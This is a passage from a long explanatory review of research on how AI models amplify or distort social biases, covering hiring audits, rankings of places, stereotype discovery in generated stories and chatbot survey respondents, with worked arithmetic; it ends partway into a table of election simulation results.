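Suppose a model's training data contains 100 stories with the same opening, and the animal is "he" in 60 of them and "she" in 40. Nothing in the opening indicates which will follow. If the model always answers "he", it is right 60% of the time. If it instead says "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40% of the time, it is right in only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

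of cases. A developer who rewards correct answers will therefore get a model that always says "he". The split in the data is 60/40 and the split in the output is 100/0, although nobody in the data was that biased.

Chatbots don't usually work in quite this way. They pick words at random according to probabilities they have learned, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likelier words. If the learned probability of "he" is p and the only alternative is "she", a temperature of T changes it to

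p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, the probability stays at 60%. At 0.5 it rises to 69%, and near 0 it approaches 100%. Finkley and colleagues tried temperatures between 0.5 and 1.25 and found little difference. Even at 0.75, the survey's 75% would rise only to about 81%, so the models must already have given "she" a very low probability.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a way to measure amplification. They used photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of people who were women:

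b = women doing the activity / (women + men doing the activity)

Amplification is b in the model's labels for new photographs minus b in the training data. (For activities in which most people are men, the measure uses men's share instead.) In the training photographs, 67% of the people cooking were women. The model labelled 84% of the people cooking in new photographs as women, which gives

0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17

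The paper's abstract gives the figures as 33% and 68%, but these are the gaps between women's and men's shares.

Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 0.05, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was higher, 0.072, for activities that were already very unequal. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training photographs and 100% in the model's labels. Zhao and colleagues reduced the average amplification by 40.5% by requiring the model's overall labels to stay close to the proportions in the training data, and the model remained about as accurate.

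The model tested is now very old, but the measure is still useful. For animal stories set by the river, it gives 0.92 − 0.75, also 0.17. That comparison uses survey answers because outsiders can't count the animals in most chatbots' training data. Models that answer surveys in place of people can exaggerate differences between groups in a similar way.

### When the comparison creates the amplification

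Amplification can also come from comparing a model's output with the wrong part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training pictures and captions are public. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much further the generated pictures were from an equal split:

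amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points.

However, many training captions mention gender, while the prompt doesn't. Among training pictures whose captions specified the engineer's gender, 40% showed women. Among the rest, only 10% did, exactly the same share as in the model's pictures. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A picture captioned just "mechanic" therefore usually shows a man, and the model learned this correctly.

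The average amplification fell as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

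The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified a man or a woman. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points, so most of the original 12.57 came from the mismatch. The exact wording of the prompt also mattered. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

Seshadri and colleagues' explanation of where the imbalance comes from doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. It matters most to anyone who wants to use the model to study its training data. It is also a reason to compare the animal stories with the survey rather than with the books, because the survey participants and the models did nearly the same task, while an author plans a character over many pages.

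### Girls who play football

Some models show a bias opposite to a familiar stereotype. For *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young schoolchild, with spelling mistakes. In each pair, one sentence fitted a stereotype about girls, such as wanting to be a nurse, and the other fitted one about boys, such as wanting to be a firefighter. Three pairs stated or strongly implied the child's gender. The researchers asked three OpenAI models ten times to imagine who wrote each sentence and give that person's name, age and gender.

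They scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, and measured how far the answers were from the stereotype:

index = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

An index of 0 means every answer fitted the stereotype, and 1 means every answer was the opposite. For the girls' sentences, all three models scored 0.05 or less. For the boys' sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 0.535, GPT-4 scored 0.312 and GPT-4o scored 0.250. GPT-3.5 made the child a girl all ten times when the child loved playing football and practised with a cousin called Michael. It made the child a girl nine times out of ten when the child was told to draw a self-portrait and drew a boy. In five of those nine cases, its reply mentioned diversity when the researchers asked about the choice.

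Fulgu and Capraro think post-training probably caused this, because efforts to include women in traditionally male roles have gone further than efforts to include men in traditionally female ones. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A model that tends to imagine any child writer as a girl would also attribute the boys' sentences to girls more often than the girls' sentences to boys. Neutral sentences, such as one about the weather, would have revealed this tendency. The study also has no human baseline, and many girls play football. GPT-4o still gave the stereotypical answer for most of the boys' sentences, so "reversal" is too strong a term for its results.

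The same study found a larger difference in moral questions. Asked to rate its agreement from 1 to 7, GPT-4 gave 1 every time to the statement that harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse was acceptable. Its average was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life, though few people would think harassment worse than killing. The difference between men and women nearly disappeared for torture, which is less prominent in debates about gender. This fits the idea that post-training had made the model especially cautious about particular topics. The bias did not appear when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations.

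### Hiring audits that disagree

Hiring audits are a better test of reversal because researchers have also run them on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared white-sounding names with Black-sounding ones, and men's names with women's. For each of 6,006 real American job advertisements, the researchers created four pairs of applicants identical except for their names. They gave a model one applicant at a time, and it answered yes or no to a phone interview.

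GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

which is close to the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found at 108 large American companies. The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later. Nine of them favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. The paper describes this as a change between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model it tested from before 2024.

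*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also found that models favoured Black and female applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias had worked in earlier, artificial tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%.

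Other researchers found the opposite for gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six smaller models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website and asked them to choose between equally qualified candidates called Mr. X and Ms. X. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. But the share of advertisements for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma.

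The difference in method could explain much of this disagreement. A model that judges applicants one at a time can accept both, so a slight preference changes only a few decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 5.8% of pairs. A forced choice between Mr. X and Ms. X, like those in the word-pairing tests, can hide how slight the preference is. The advertisements also came from different countries. About 2% of the Indian ones explicitly asked for a man or a woman, and the models usually complied.

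*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites an audit by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the advertisement. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi changed one model's choices by telling it to adopt different personalities. The model, Llama 3.1, normally chose the woman for 41% of advertisements, but this fell to 11% when it was told to be disagreeable and rose above 95% when it was told to be very open to new experiences.

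### A mirror that someone has adjusted

These results make it hard to infer society's attitudes from a model's outputs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, and GPT-4o mini (2024) favoured Black applicants by 0.61. GPT-5.4 mini (2026) favoured Black applicants by 0.14, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. American employers are very unlikely to have changed in the same way over those years.

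If post-training caused the change, a simplified account of a model's output is

gap in output = gap learned from people + change made in post-training

GPT-4o mini's −0.61 could then come from a learned gap of 1.6 points and a change of −2.21, or from a learned gap of zero and a change of −0.61. You can't tell which from the output alone. Even a model with no gap in its output may have learned a prejudice that post-training happened to cancel out.

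The distortion varies between models and between ways of asking the question, so researchers can't measure it once and correct for it.

A model may still preserve some of the pattern across occupations or animals when it gets the overall share of women or female characters wrong. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model so that it chose women for half of the advertisements. The models still tended to choose women for traditionally female occupations and men for traditionally male ones. Gemma favoured women most before the adjustment, but it separated men and women into different occupations more than any other model. In the animal stories, more than half of the few female characters were cats, the animal that people also most often made female. The ranking of occupations or animals may therefore be better evidence about people than the overall share, although it also needs to be checked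 against people's own answers.

### People who learn from a biased model

Models can also change the people who use them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with a task that has correct answers. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

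The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgments. It answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. To find out why it exaggerated such a small bias, they trained it again on different answers. The table shows how far the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Answers used for training | Excess in the training answers | Excess in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
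| Correct answers, with a few changed to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgments | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean towards "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

The model learned to use the faces when the training answers were mostly correct, because the faces were then the best guide to the answers. When the answers were random, the faces were useless for predicting them, and the model did best by always saying "sad". This is direct evidence that amplification depends on noise. People's judgments are often inconsistent, so models trained on them are at particular risk of amplification.

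Next, 50 new participants did the task with the model trained on human judgments. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave "sad" as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the final round. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's response to that set, so they had started to judge new faces differently and weren't just copying the model.

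The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the model, and the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model but only 11% of those with another person. The researchers also mislabelled the source, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of who people thought gave them. People became somewhat biased when they thought the model's answers came from a person, and when they thought a person's answers came from a model. The effect was strongest when a model gave the answers and people knew it. In the Airbnb experiments, people readily saw bias in an algorithm, but researchers had told them what to look for, which nobody did for these participants.

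In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points shifted people's estimates upwards by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, both algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

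In the final experiment, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants saw photographs of six people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this repeatedly, before and after viewing the generated pictures. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a separate group that viewed abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States, and Glickman and Sharot estimate that a white man is not the best guess.

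This is better evidence of cause and effect than the Google search experiment on age, in which participants chose their own pictures. But Glickman and Sharot tested people right after showing them the pictures, and don't know how long the effect lasts. They call the process a feedback loop, although the main experiments followed it only from people to a model and back to people. To show that the bias keeps growing, someone would have to train another model on the altered judgments and repeat the cycle.

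## Stereotypes no survey had listed: rankings of places and invented characters

In most of the chatbot tests described so far, researchers chose in advance which associations to check, such as women with family or Black people with unpleasant words, so they could find only stereotypes they already had in mind. To find others, researchers can ask a model about so many traits that some have never appeared in a survey, or let it write freely and then look for traits that often appear together.

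### Twenty million questions about places

Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), put 20.3 million questions about places to GPT-4o mini, the model that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to write résumés. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, the researchers told the model to pick one and reply with only its name, because ChatGPT tends to avoid such questions. When they asked it for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria, although the countries it mentioned were all rich and mostly Western.

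The study covered 311 comparisons. Some were close to existing statistics, such as which country has the fastest-growing technology sector. Others, such as where people are happier or smarter, were less closely tied to anything measured. For a few, such as where people are stingier or where the "vibes" are better, there was hardly any data to consult. The researchers compared 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

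In early tests, the model always chose the first country for some questions, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. For each comparison between countries, this took

197 × 196 = 38,612 questions

A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model chose its rival both times. If the answer changed with the order, neither country gained or lost a point. The totals, which could range from −196 to 196, determined the countries' ranking.

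About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions, such as where people are uglier, lazier or more stupid, and rarest for questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability. Some of the rankings that made headlines, such as those for stupidity and laziness, are therefore based on the fewest clear answers. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that post-training made the model less likely to judge individuals. That is plausible, but the 16% figure combines ties and refusals, so it doesn't show how often the model refused to answer and how often its answers showed no stable preference.

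### Smart countries and good bread

For "Where is smarter", every high-income country was in the top group, along with some emerging economies such as China and India. Most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad came last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District, which are richer and get more national media coverage, scored far higher than Amazonas and Maranhão in the north, where most people are mixed-race, Black or Indigenous.

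France ranked first for both artistic people and bread. Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'* reports that Burnley, Bradford and Belfast ranked highest for racism among British towns. A third of Bradford's population is not white. The model may have linked the town with racism because people there have suffered from it, or because news reports discuss it. A one-word answer doesn't show whether the ranking reflects one of these causes or a belief that the residents are racist.

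Kerche and colleagues propose five overlapping kinds of bias to explain such results.

| Kind of bias | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Favours places with plenty of accessible text, especially in English | Brunei and the Marshall Islands, with small populations, rank lowest for artistic people and bread |
| Pattern | Repeats word pairings that are common, whatever the evidence | Rich countries rank as smarter |
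| Averaging | Blends many sources into one impression, which a single famous theme can dominate | Iran ranks first for poetry, probably because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Repeats clichés that look too harmless to filter out | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best vibes |
| Proxy | Substitutes something countable for something vague | Countries with many start-ups rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

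The list is a useful set of hypotheses, but the study doesn't test them. The researchers could not see OpenAI's training data, and they describe their account as interpretive. They developed it by reading the maps and did not calculate how the rankings correlate with income, population or any other outside measure. Some of the explanations would also fit either a high or a low ranking, so the rankings aren't evidence for them. For example, a shortage of text is used to explain both why Western Sahara came last for musicians and how a few well-known poets could put Iran first.

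Public training data would allow a better test, as it did for Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers. Researchers could count how often the text mentions each country and in what terms, then see which count best predicts the rankings. In the University of Kentucky's account of the study, Zook says companies need to be clearer about where their data comes from.

### How firm the preferences are

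When the researchers repeated a question, the model gave the same answer 97% of the time. This sounds like a firm opinion, but they had set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to only 0.1. Suppose the model has learned a 60% probability for Germany and 40% for Brazil. By the temperature formula used earlier for the animal stories, the probability that it answers "Germany" becomes

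0.6^10 / (0.6^10 + 0.4^10) = 98%

Two answers in a row would then match about 97% of the time. The researchers' reported figure is therefore what one would expect even if every preference were only 60 to 40. As in the word-pairing tests, the scores can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

The choices were also not always transitive. A model could choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Kerche and colleagues found this in every model they tested, so they compared every pair instead of inferring some results from others. Adding up points always produces a ranking, even from inconsistent choices. Suppose a model picks Italy's bread over Greece's, Greece's over Spain's and Turkey's, and Spain's and Turkey's over Italy's. Greece scores 2 − 1 = 1 and Italy scores 1 − 2 = −1, so Greece ranks higher even though the model picked Italy's bread over Greece's. If such cycles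 are common, the model's choices don't reflect a single scale of "better bread", and a place's exact position in the ranking means little.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI said in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* that research based on forced choices and older models doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. It made a similar complaint to The Telegraph about the one-word answers and said its latest product had additional safeguards.

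Kerche and colleagues partly answer this objection. They sent their questions through an interface that other companies' software uses to query the model, and they argue that this is a public OpenAI product and so part of how people use the technology. But they also say that they wanted to imitate ordinary users, and few users forbid ChatGPT to explain its answers. The researchers accept that forced choices suppress nuance and may hide the effects of attempts to reduce bias, and that the rankings may change as OpenAI updates its models.

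An earlier dispute about political bias shows how much the question format can matter. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that ChatGPT mostly refused to give political opinions when asked for them directly, but answered directly about 80% of the time when told to pick from multiple-choice options. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show any sign of political bias.

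OpenAI's objection is a good one about how often ChatGPT insults Mississippi in everyday use, but a weaker one about what the model has learned. A model can have a strong association that it rarely expresses in ordinary answers, just as people can hold prejudices they rarely voice. A forced choice may reveal such an association, but it may also produce an answer when the model has almost no preference.

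The complaint about older models is partly due to timing, since the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2025. GPT-4o mini's answers differed in only 3% of cases from those of the larger GPT-4o, then the most advanced model available to them. However, they compared the two models on just one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly.

Other researchers have since put forced choices about countries to newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and others, again asking about each pair in both orders. It lets the model give a brief reason before choosing, and it calculates rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings. This gives each country a strength, s, and assumes that

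P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Unlike simple points, these strengths reflect how lopsided the choices are, but the formula assumes that the choices fit a single scale, which was not true of the models Kerche and colleagues studied. The dashboard shows that newer models can still yield rankings of countries. It doesn't show whether the old stereotypes persist, because its questions are about which country's growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts to be a force for good, not about whose people are smarter.

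### What a ranking measures when nothing can check it

Some of the 311 comparisons can be checked at least partly against factual records. Researchers could compare the safety ranking with murder rates, as Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with the census. No such record exists for vibes or stinginess, so those rankings can only be compared with what people think.

A trait that seems unmeasured may still have a published ranking. ChatGPT ranks Mississippi as the laziest American state. Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* points out that a "Couch Potato Index" published by The Washington Post in 2015 also put southern states at the top. The index used measures such as time spent watching television and the number of fast-food restaurants. If the model learned its answer from articles like the Post's, its ranking reflects a newspaper's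 choice of statistics at least as much as a widespread belief about Mississippi.

Another possibility is that the model's answers to many different questions reflect one general impression of which places are good. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In the three cities, the model ranked whiter and richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful, and the researchers found the same pattern when they asked which neighbourhoods were uglier, smellier or more ignorant. Because all four rankings follow wealth and race, they may reflect a single stereotype.

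But a halo effect can't explain all the rankings. Among 91 American cities, Chicago ranked fifth for food and in the top ten for fashion, but 13th for smelliness and in the bottom ten for friendliness. Nigeria ranked high for music, although most of Africa ranked low for intelligence. The model has evidently learned to associate some places with particular traits. Correlating all 311 rankings with one another would show how many separate patterns they contain.

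It would also help to ask people the same questions. Few people have an opinion about whether people in Chad or Laos are smarter, but if forced to choose, many would probably guess, perhaps based on wealth or which name they knew. If their guesses matched the model's, that would suggest that both rely on similar clues, not that anyone had a stereotype about Chad before being asked.

Without a human baseline, the study also can't support the word "amplifies" in the title of Kerche and Graham (2026), *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. The researchers measured only the model's bias, not the bias in the data it learned from. They do show that the model's answers are far from random, even for questions with almost no data.

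### Finding groups without naming them

With forced choices, researchers don't need existing surveys, but they still have to list every trait and group. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) showed how to do without either list. Its method starts with a word embedding (which represents each word by numbers that reflect how people use it) and a large set of first names from American birth records.

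The program sorts the names into 12 groups by how similar their numbers are, without any information about race, sex or age. It also sorts the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food or jobs. For each group of names, it then picks up to three words from each topic that are closer to that group than to the others.

With so many words, some will be close to any group by chance. To estimate how close, the program randomly rotates all the words relative to the names, which destroys any real connection, and repeats the search 10,000 times. It keeps an association only if it is stronger than these random searches would normally produce.

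In an embedding trained on Google News, this left 235 associations. One group of names, including Yael and Moses, was associated with the food words "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel". The researchers recognised these names as Israeli and say they might not have thought of including them. Another group, of names belonging mostly to Hispanic people, was close to "undocumented" and "drug traffickers". A group of mostly male names was close to "aggravated robbery", and about a third of the people with those names were Black.

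The researchers then checked whether people recognised the results. They showed American online workers the words and the groups of names from the 12 strongest topics, and asked which group society would stereotypically link with each set of words. Workers earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority. They chose from about eight groups on average, so random guessing would have matched the program about one time in eight. The most popular answer matched it 72% of the time for the Google News embedding, and 80% and 48% for two embeddings trained on web text.

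The researchers had people choose without knowing the program's answer, instead of asking them whether an association looked like a stereotype. This avoids the problem that people can find a reason for almost any pairing once they have seen it. The paper gives the example of linking the colour red with a group.

However, the check can only confirm stereotypes that people already recognise. When the workers disagreed with the program, it might have picked up noise or found a real pattern in the text that nobody had noticed. The method also finds only groups with distinctive names. It produced no group of Asian Americans from first names, but did from surnames.

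### From names to stories

With chatbots, researchers can search whole stories for associations. This method also answers OpenAI's objection to forced choices, since people do ask chatbots for stories. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that OpenAI's own tests found the strongest gender biases in open-ended creative tasks, although blatant stereotypes were rare and older models produced more of them.

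Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked three small models for stories about characters of a given gender, race or religion in 87 places, such as a school. Another model listed each character's main qualities, and the researchers then merged similar descriptions with separate software that measures how close phrases are in meaning. The researchers then looked for descriptions that were unusually common for one group. For a group A and a description Y, their score is

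S = (stories about A with Y − lowest such number for any other group) / all stories about A

A description counted if this was above zero, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the description wasn't true by definition, as "female" is for women.

Because the method subtracts the lowest number, it could link a trait to one group even when the trait is more common in another. Suppose each of four racial groups has 100 stories, and the main character is an entrepreneur in 30 of the stories about Black people, 40 about white people, 20 about Middle Eastern people and 10 about Asian people. The score for entrepreneurs would be (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2 for Black characters and 0.3 for white characters. In the study's results, "nostalgic" is among the strongest associations for both white and Asian characters in stories set in the same kind of place.

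Pan and colleagues say that their method uncovers associations beyond the usual stereotypes, such as Black people as entrepreneurs and Asian people as medical professionals. The association of Asian people with medicine is already familiar. The association of Black people with entrepreneurship is more surprising, but it is unclear whether it comes from the training text or from developers' efforts to make models portray Black people positively.

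The number of associations also depended on the tone of the request. In stories with two characters, one model produced 277 associations for women when the prompt set no tone, 423 when it was asked for both good and bad experiences, and 524 when it was asked for difficulties and conflict. With the negative prompt, Asian characters were more likely to struggle to communicate and Black characters to face racial tension. A stereotype may therefore not appear in cheerful stories, but asking for difficulties also pushes the model to invent them.

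### How StereoTales counts associations

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search with 23 recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Such models do almost perfectly on older tests that ask them to recognise stereotypes, and Claude 4.6 Opus scores 99.7% on one of these, BBQ.

Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The facts came from a list of 79, covering 19 attributes such as age, religion, income and profession. With 36 situations and 10 languages, this produced

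79 × 36 × 10 × 23 = 654,120 stories

of about 200 words each. If the prompt said only that the character was Jewish, the model was free to choose the character's job, sex and income. Three other models then read each story and recorded all 19 attributes.

To measure an association, the researchers used a quantity called lift, which is how much likelier a trait becomes when the prompt fixes another one:

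lift = P(trait, given the fixed fact) / P(trait)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model writes 500 stories in which the prompt sets the character's religion, 100 for each of five religions. In all, 30 characters work in finance, or 6%. Among the 100 Jewish characters, 18 do, or 18%. The lift is

0.18 / 0.06 = 3

The overall 6% includes the Jewish characters. Only 12 of the other 400 characters, or 3%, work in finance, so a lift of 3 here means that Jewish characters are six times as likely as the others to work in finance. But lift measures how unusual a combination is, not how common, and 82% of the Jewish characters have other jobs.

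The researchers kept associations with a lift of at least 2. This makes rare traits easier to flag than common ones. If 55% of all characters are women and every nurse is a woman, the lift is only 1 / 0.55 = 1.8, so the method misses the stereotype.

They also had to allow for the number of tests. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Among 10,000 pairs of traits with no real connection, about 500 would pass. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It orders the m results by their p-values (the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance) and finds the last one, in position k, for which

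p ≤ 0.05 × k / [m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)]

It accepts that result and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should be false. The sum in brackets, about 7.5 for 1,000 tests, makes the rule strict enough to work even when the tests depend on one another, as they do when they use the same stories.

The researchers applied this rule separately to each model, first with all languages together and then one language at a time, and found 1,580 different associations in total. The 5% limit may not hold for this combined list, because a real association that turns up in ten models counts only once, while false ones are scattered at random and nearly all count separately. Associations found in many models are therefore more trustworthy than those found in only one.

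### Stereotypes that models share and stereotypes that change with language

Most of the associations were harmless, such as farmers living in the countryside or older people being retired. A panel of human raters judged 15% of them to be harmful stereotypes. Every model produced some, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. Twelve tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance, and ten tended to make rich characters Jewish. Only three disproportionately gave women administrative jobs when the stories from all languages were combined.

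Only a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, though Le Jeune and colleagues describe them as largely shared and suggest that they come from similar training data and methods. That share may understate the overlap, because a model with a lift of 1.9 counts as not having the association. Still, the figures aren't evidence that the models have all learned the same set of stereotypes.

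The harmful associations varied greatly by language. Within each model, about half of them appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages spoken in developing countries. The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped strongly, and those in Spanish and Portuguese less so. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including those linking disability with poverty and women with administrative work.

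The researchers conclude that a model adopts the cultural outlook that goes with the language of the prompt. The results for Christians show why such findings can be hard to interpret. Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian, where one might expect fewer. Le Jeune and colleagues think that in English, for example, models often turn a character described only as Christian into a working-class Latin American immigrant and add the stereotypes about that group. If so, the apparent prejudice about religion is really about class and immigration, and the method can't separate the two because it counts pairs of traits.

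In a smaller test, the researchers changed the instructions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Who decides what is harmful

The raters were 247 people in the United Kingdom, nearly 90% of them white. About eight people judged each association, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose a single country because raters from different cultures would often have disagreed. But British raters may not recognise a stereotype that would offend people in India or Ukraine, so the comparison between languages is less reliable for harmful associations than for associations in general.

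The raters saw each association and then said whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The 2018 study avoided this kind of question because people may agree that a pairing is a stereotype even if they have never come across it.

The same people also said whether each pattern was common in the real world. These opinions can't serve as ground truth, since the raters may share the stereotype. Official statistics could settle some cases, as many countries record people's sex, occupation, education and income. For example, the link between poverty and disability may be accurate and still hurtful, because disability can make it harder to earn a living. Comparing the stories with a census would show whether the models exaggerate the link.

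The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues note that work on fairness has long focused on gender, which may explain the difference.

Most of the study's authors work for Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems. A finding that every leading model has problems that standard tests miss is good for its business. This is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the study, which Giskard has made easier by publishing the stories, the ratings and its code.

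### New or merely unlisted

A stereotype can be missing from researchers' lists and still be widely known. The stereotype linking Jewish people with money is centuries old. Caliskan and colleagues had already tested whether text links women with family and men with careers, and the link between women and administrative work is a closely related stereotype. In these cases, the open search confirmed that old stereotypes still appear in current models' stories, but it didn't discover the stereotypes.

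The association of non-binary people with creative jobs is a better example of what an open search can add. It appeared in every model, and the many tests of gender bias that compare only men and women couldn't have found it. But the raters considered it a harmful stereotype, so it was probably not new to them.

The strangest result is that, in English, models tended to make asexual characters South Asian. This might reflect a belief somewhere in the training text, or it might be an accident of how models invent characters. If a model often uses the same few names for quiet, reserved people and some of those names are Indian, the association would appear even if nobody held the stereotype. The stories alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

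Researchers could test whether people share a model's associations by giving them the same prompts, as The Pudding did with its story about a bear going to the river. If people also made asexual characters South Asian more often than other characters, the model would have revealed a human association that nobody had thought to measure. Otherwise, the association would be evidence about the model. Neither StereoTales nor the study of places included this step. Ludwig and Mullainathan took an equivalent step when they checked the features that strangers had named in artificial faces against judges' real decisions.

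## Chatbots in place of survey respondents

Some researchers and companies want to use chatbots' answers in place of people's, because a survey can take months and a chatbot can fill in thousands of questionnaires much faster. Researchers can check whether this works by giving a chatbot questions that people have already answered in opinion surveys and comparing the answers. This comparison is the most direct test of whether a model's output can measure attitudes.

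### How to make a synthetic respondent

A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer a survey as a person with a given description. The descriptions are often of participants in a real survey. For a 45-year-old white woman who goes to church and calls herself conservative, for example, researchers write these facts into the prompt, add a question with its permitted answers and record the model's choice. Repeating this for every participant produces a simulated survey with the same mix of people as the real one.

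The mix matters because people who write online aren't typical of the population. Suppose that, in a model's answers, 80% of rural people and 30% of urban people agree with a statement. If rural people make up 20% of the population, the estimate for the whole population is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%

It doesn't matter how little of the training text came from rural people, as long as the model has correctly learned that 80% of them agree.

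Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced this method as "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in a journal in 2023). They argued that a language model contains many biases, each matching a different group of people, and that a suitable description brings out the bias of a given group. To test this, they gave GPT-3 descriptions of participants in a large American election survey and compared the votes it generated with the participants' own.

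| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

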